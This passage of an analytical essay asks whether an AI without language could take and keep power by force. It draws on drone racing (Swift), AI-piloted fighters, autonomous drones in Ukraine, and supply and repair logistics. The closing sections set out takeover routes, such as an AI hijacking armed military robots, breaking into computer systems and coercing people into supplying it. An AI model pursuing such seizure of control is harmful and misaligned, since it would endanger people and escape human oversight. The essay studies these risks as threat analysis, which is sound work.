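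But a Stratego piece has one of a dozen agreed ranks, and there is no agreed list of the beliefs a person might hold. A security guard who finds a door open may think that a colleague forgot to lock it, that a burglar is inside or that the lock is broken. The guard will do something different in each case, but the video of the guard looking at the door is the same in all three.

Some researchers want to add beliefs, desires and intentions to world models, an approach called mental world modelling. gen-ai.news' *World models that ignore human beliefs predict the wrong actions* (2026) reports that weaker language models using this approach predicted people's actions better than stronger ones without it. The hardest part was tracking how events change beliefs while beliefs change what people do next. The models compared had all learned from text, so the result supports modelling beliefs but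 doesn't show that an agent trained on video could do it. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a similar design, argues that ordinary world models are poorly suited to the task because they learn from observation, and nobody can observe a mental state from outside.

People infer each other's beliefs from behaviour all the time, so this does not always require language. But the Nicaraguan homesigners' trouble with false-belief tests suggests that learning to do so by observation, without conversation, is slow.

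Forecasting events well isn't enough either. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests language models on simulated societies. GLM-5.3 was the best model at predicting quantities but did worse than chance at inferring the characters' traits. Most models could usually predict the direction of an intervention's effect, but nearly all of them estimated its size less accurately than a rule that always predicted no effect. So even models trained on a great deal of text about people are unreliable at predicting the effects of intervening in people's lives.

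An AI without language can therefore influence many people at once if someone has already built the feed or market and it has a number to maximise. It can also make and break alliances where everyone knows the rules. Nobody has demonstrated a way to get a particular person to do an unfamiliar job without language, because using language is so much easier.

### Fighting skill

Agents without language do much better at controlling fast machines. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported that their system Swift had beaten three champion drone racers. Pilots in this sport watch through an onboard camera as they fly small four-rotor drones through gates at up to about 100 kilometres per hour. Swift flew the same kind of drone using only the drone's own camera, motion sensors and computer.

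One part of Swift used the camera and sensors to estimate where the drone was and how fast it was moving. A small neural network then turned this estimate and the position of the next gate into commands for thrust and rotation. Reinforcement learning in a simulator trained the network, with a reward for approaching the next gate and keeping it in view, and a penalty for crashing. Training took less than an hour on one workstation.

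A policy that exploits a simulator's mistakes will crash a real drone. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, measured the simulator's prediction errors, and trained the policy further with those errors added to the simulation. Their system, Swift, won 15 of its 25 races against human pilots who had a week to practise on the course. It also set the fastest time, about half a second faster than the best human time.

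Swift meets the strict definition of language-free, and language would have slowed it down. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, while GPT-6 Astra needed Portal to pause between moves. But Swift knew the course in advance, couldn't continue after a crash, and could have been disrupted by a change in lighting. It also ignored the other drone, which is a serious gap for a system that would have to fight an opponent. Four of its ten losses came from collisions with the opposing drone.

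AI agents have since flown aircraft outside the laboratory. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi that its developers hadn't designed, using one camera and a neural network that controlled the motors directly. In 2023, DARPA had AI agents fly a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against one flown by a human pilot. In 2025, the German company Helsing tested an AI agent in a Gripen fighter, where it manoeuvred for long-range combat and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The modified F-16 and the Gripen both carried people who could take over.

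Simpler systems are already used in war. Once a person has chosen a target, many drones in Ukraine can follow it by themselves for the last part of their flight, so jamming the radio link no longer saves the target. In 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The drone doesn't need to understand language to do this, but the person choosing the target may rely on intercepted calls, written reports and orders.

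### Getting and keeping the machines

To hold power by force, an AI would need a supply of parts, fuel and ammunition for as long as people kept resisting. A racing drone flies for a few minutes before someone has to change its battery. Armed forces also depend on resupply, but on a much larger scale. Ukraine said it made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and its army used them up quickly.

It would also need repairs, which depend heavily on records. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office found that F-35 fighters were fit to fly a mission only about 55% of the time. The causes included shortages of spare parts, too little training for mechanics, and a lack of technical data that the manufacturer held. The mechanics struggled without the right manuals even though they could read. A robot that had to learn how a jet engine works by taking it apart would do worse, and today's robots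 have trouble handling even familiar objects when the camera has moved.

Factories can run without much conversation. The Japanese company Fanuc has for years used robots to build other robots, with nobody on the factory floor for weeks at a time. But people designed the robots and the production line, and suppliers deliver the parts under contracts. When a supplier goes bankrupt or changes a component, someone has to read the notice and find a replacement.

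An AI could avoid much of this by taking over machines that people had already armed and fuelled, as in Bostrom's example of hijacking military robots. It would then have to break into computer systems, and it would have only the fuel and ammunition already on hand. It could also make people supply and repair the machines, but it would have to tell them what it wanted.

Winning a fight therefore doesn't require language, and agents trained by reward may be better at it than language models because they react much faster. An AI without language that controlled enough weapons could do terrible damage in a few days. But keeping power for months would depend on mechanics, suppliers and paperwork, and language is the easiest way to manage all three. The alternative is a fully automatic supply chain from the mine to the battlefield that repairs itself and copes with shortages, and nobody has built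 anything close to one.
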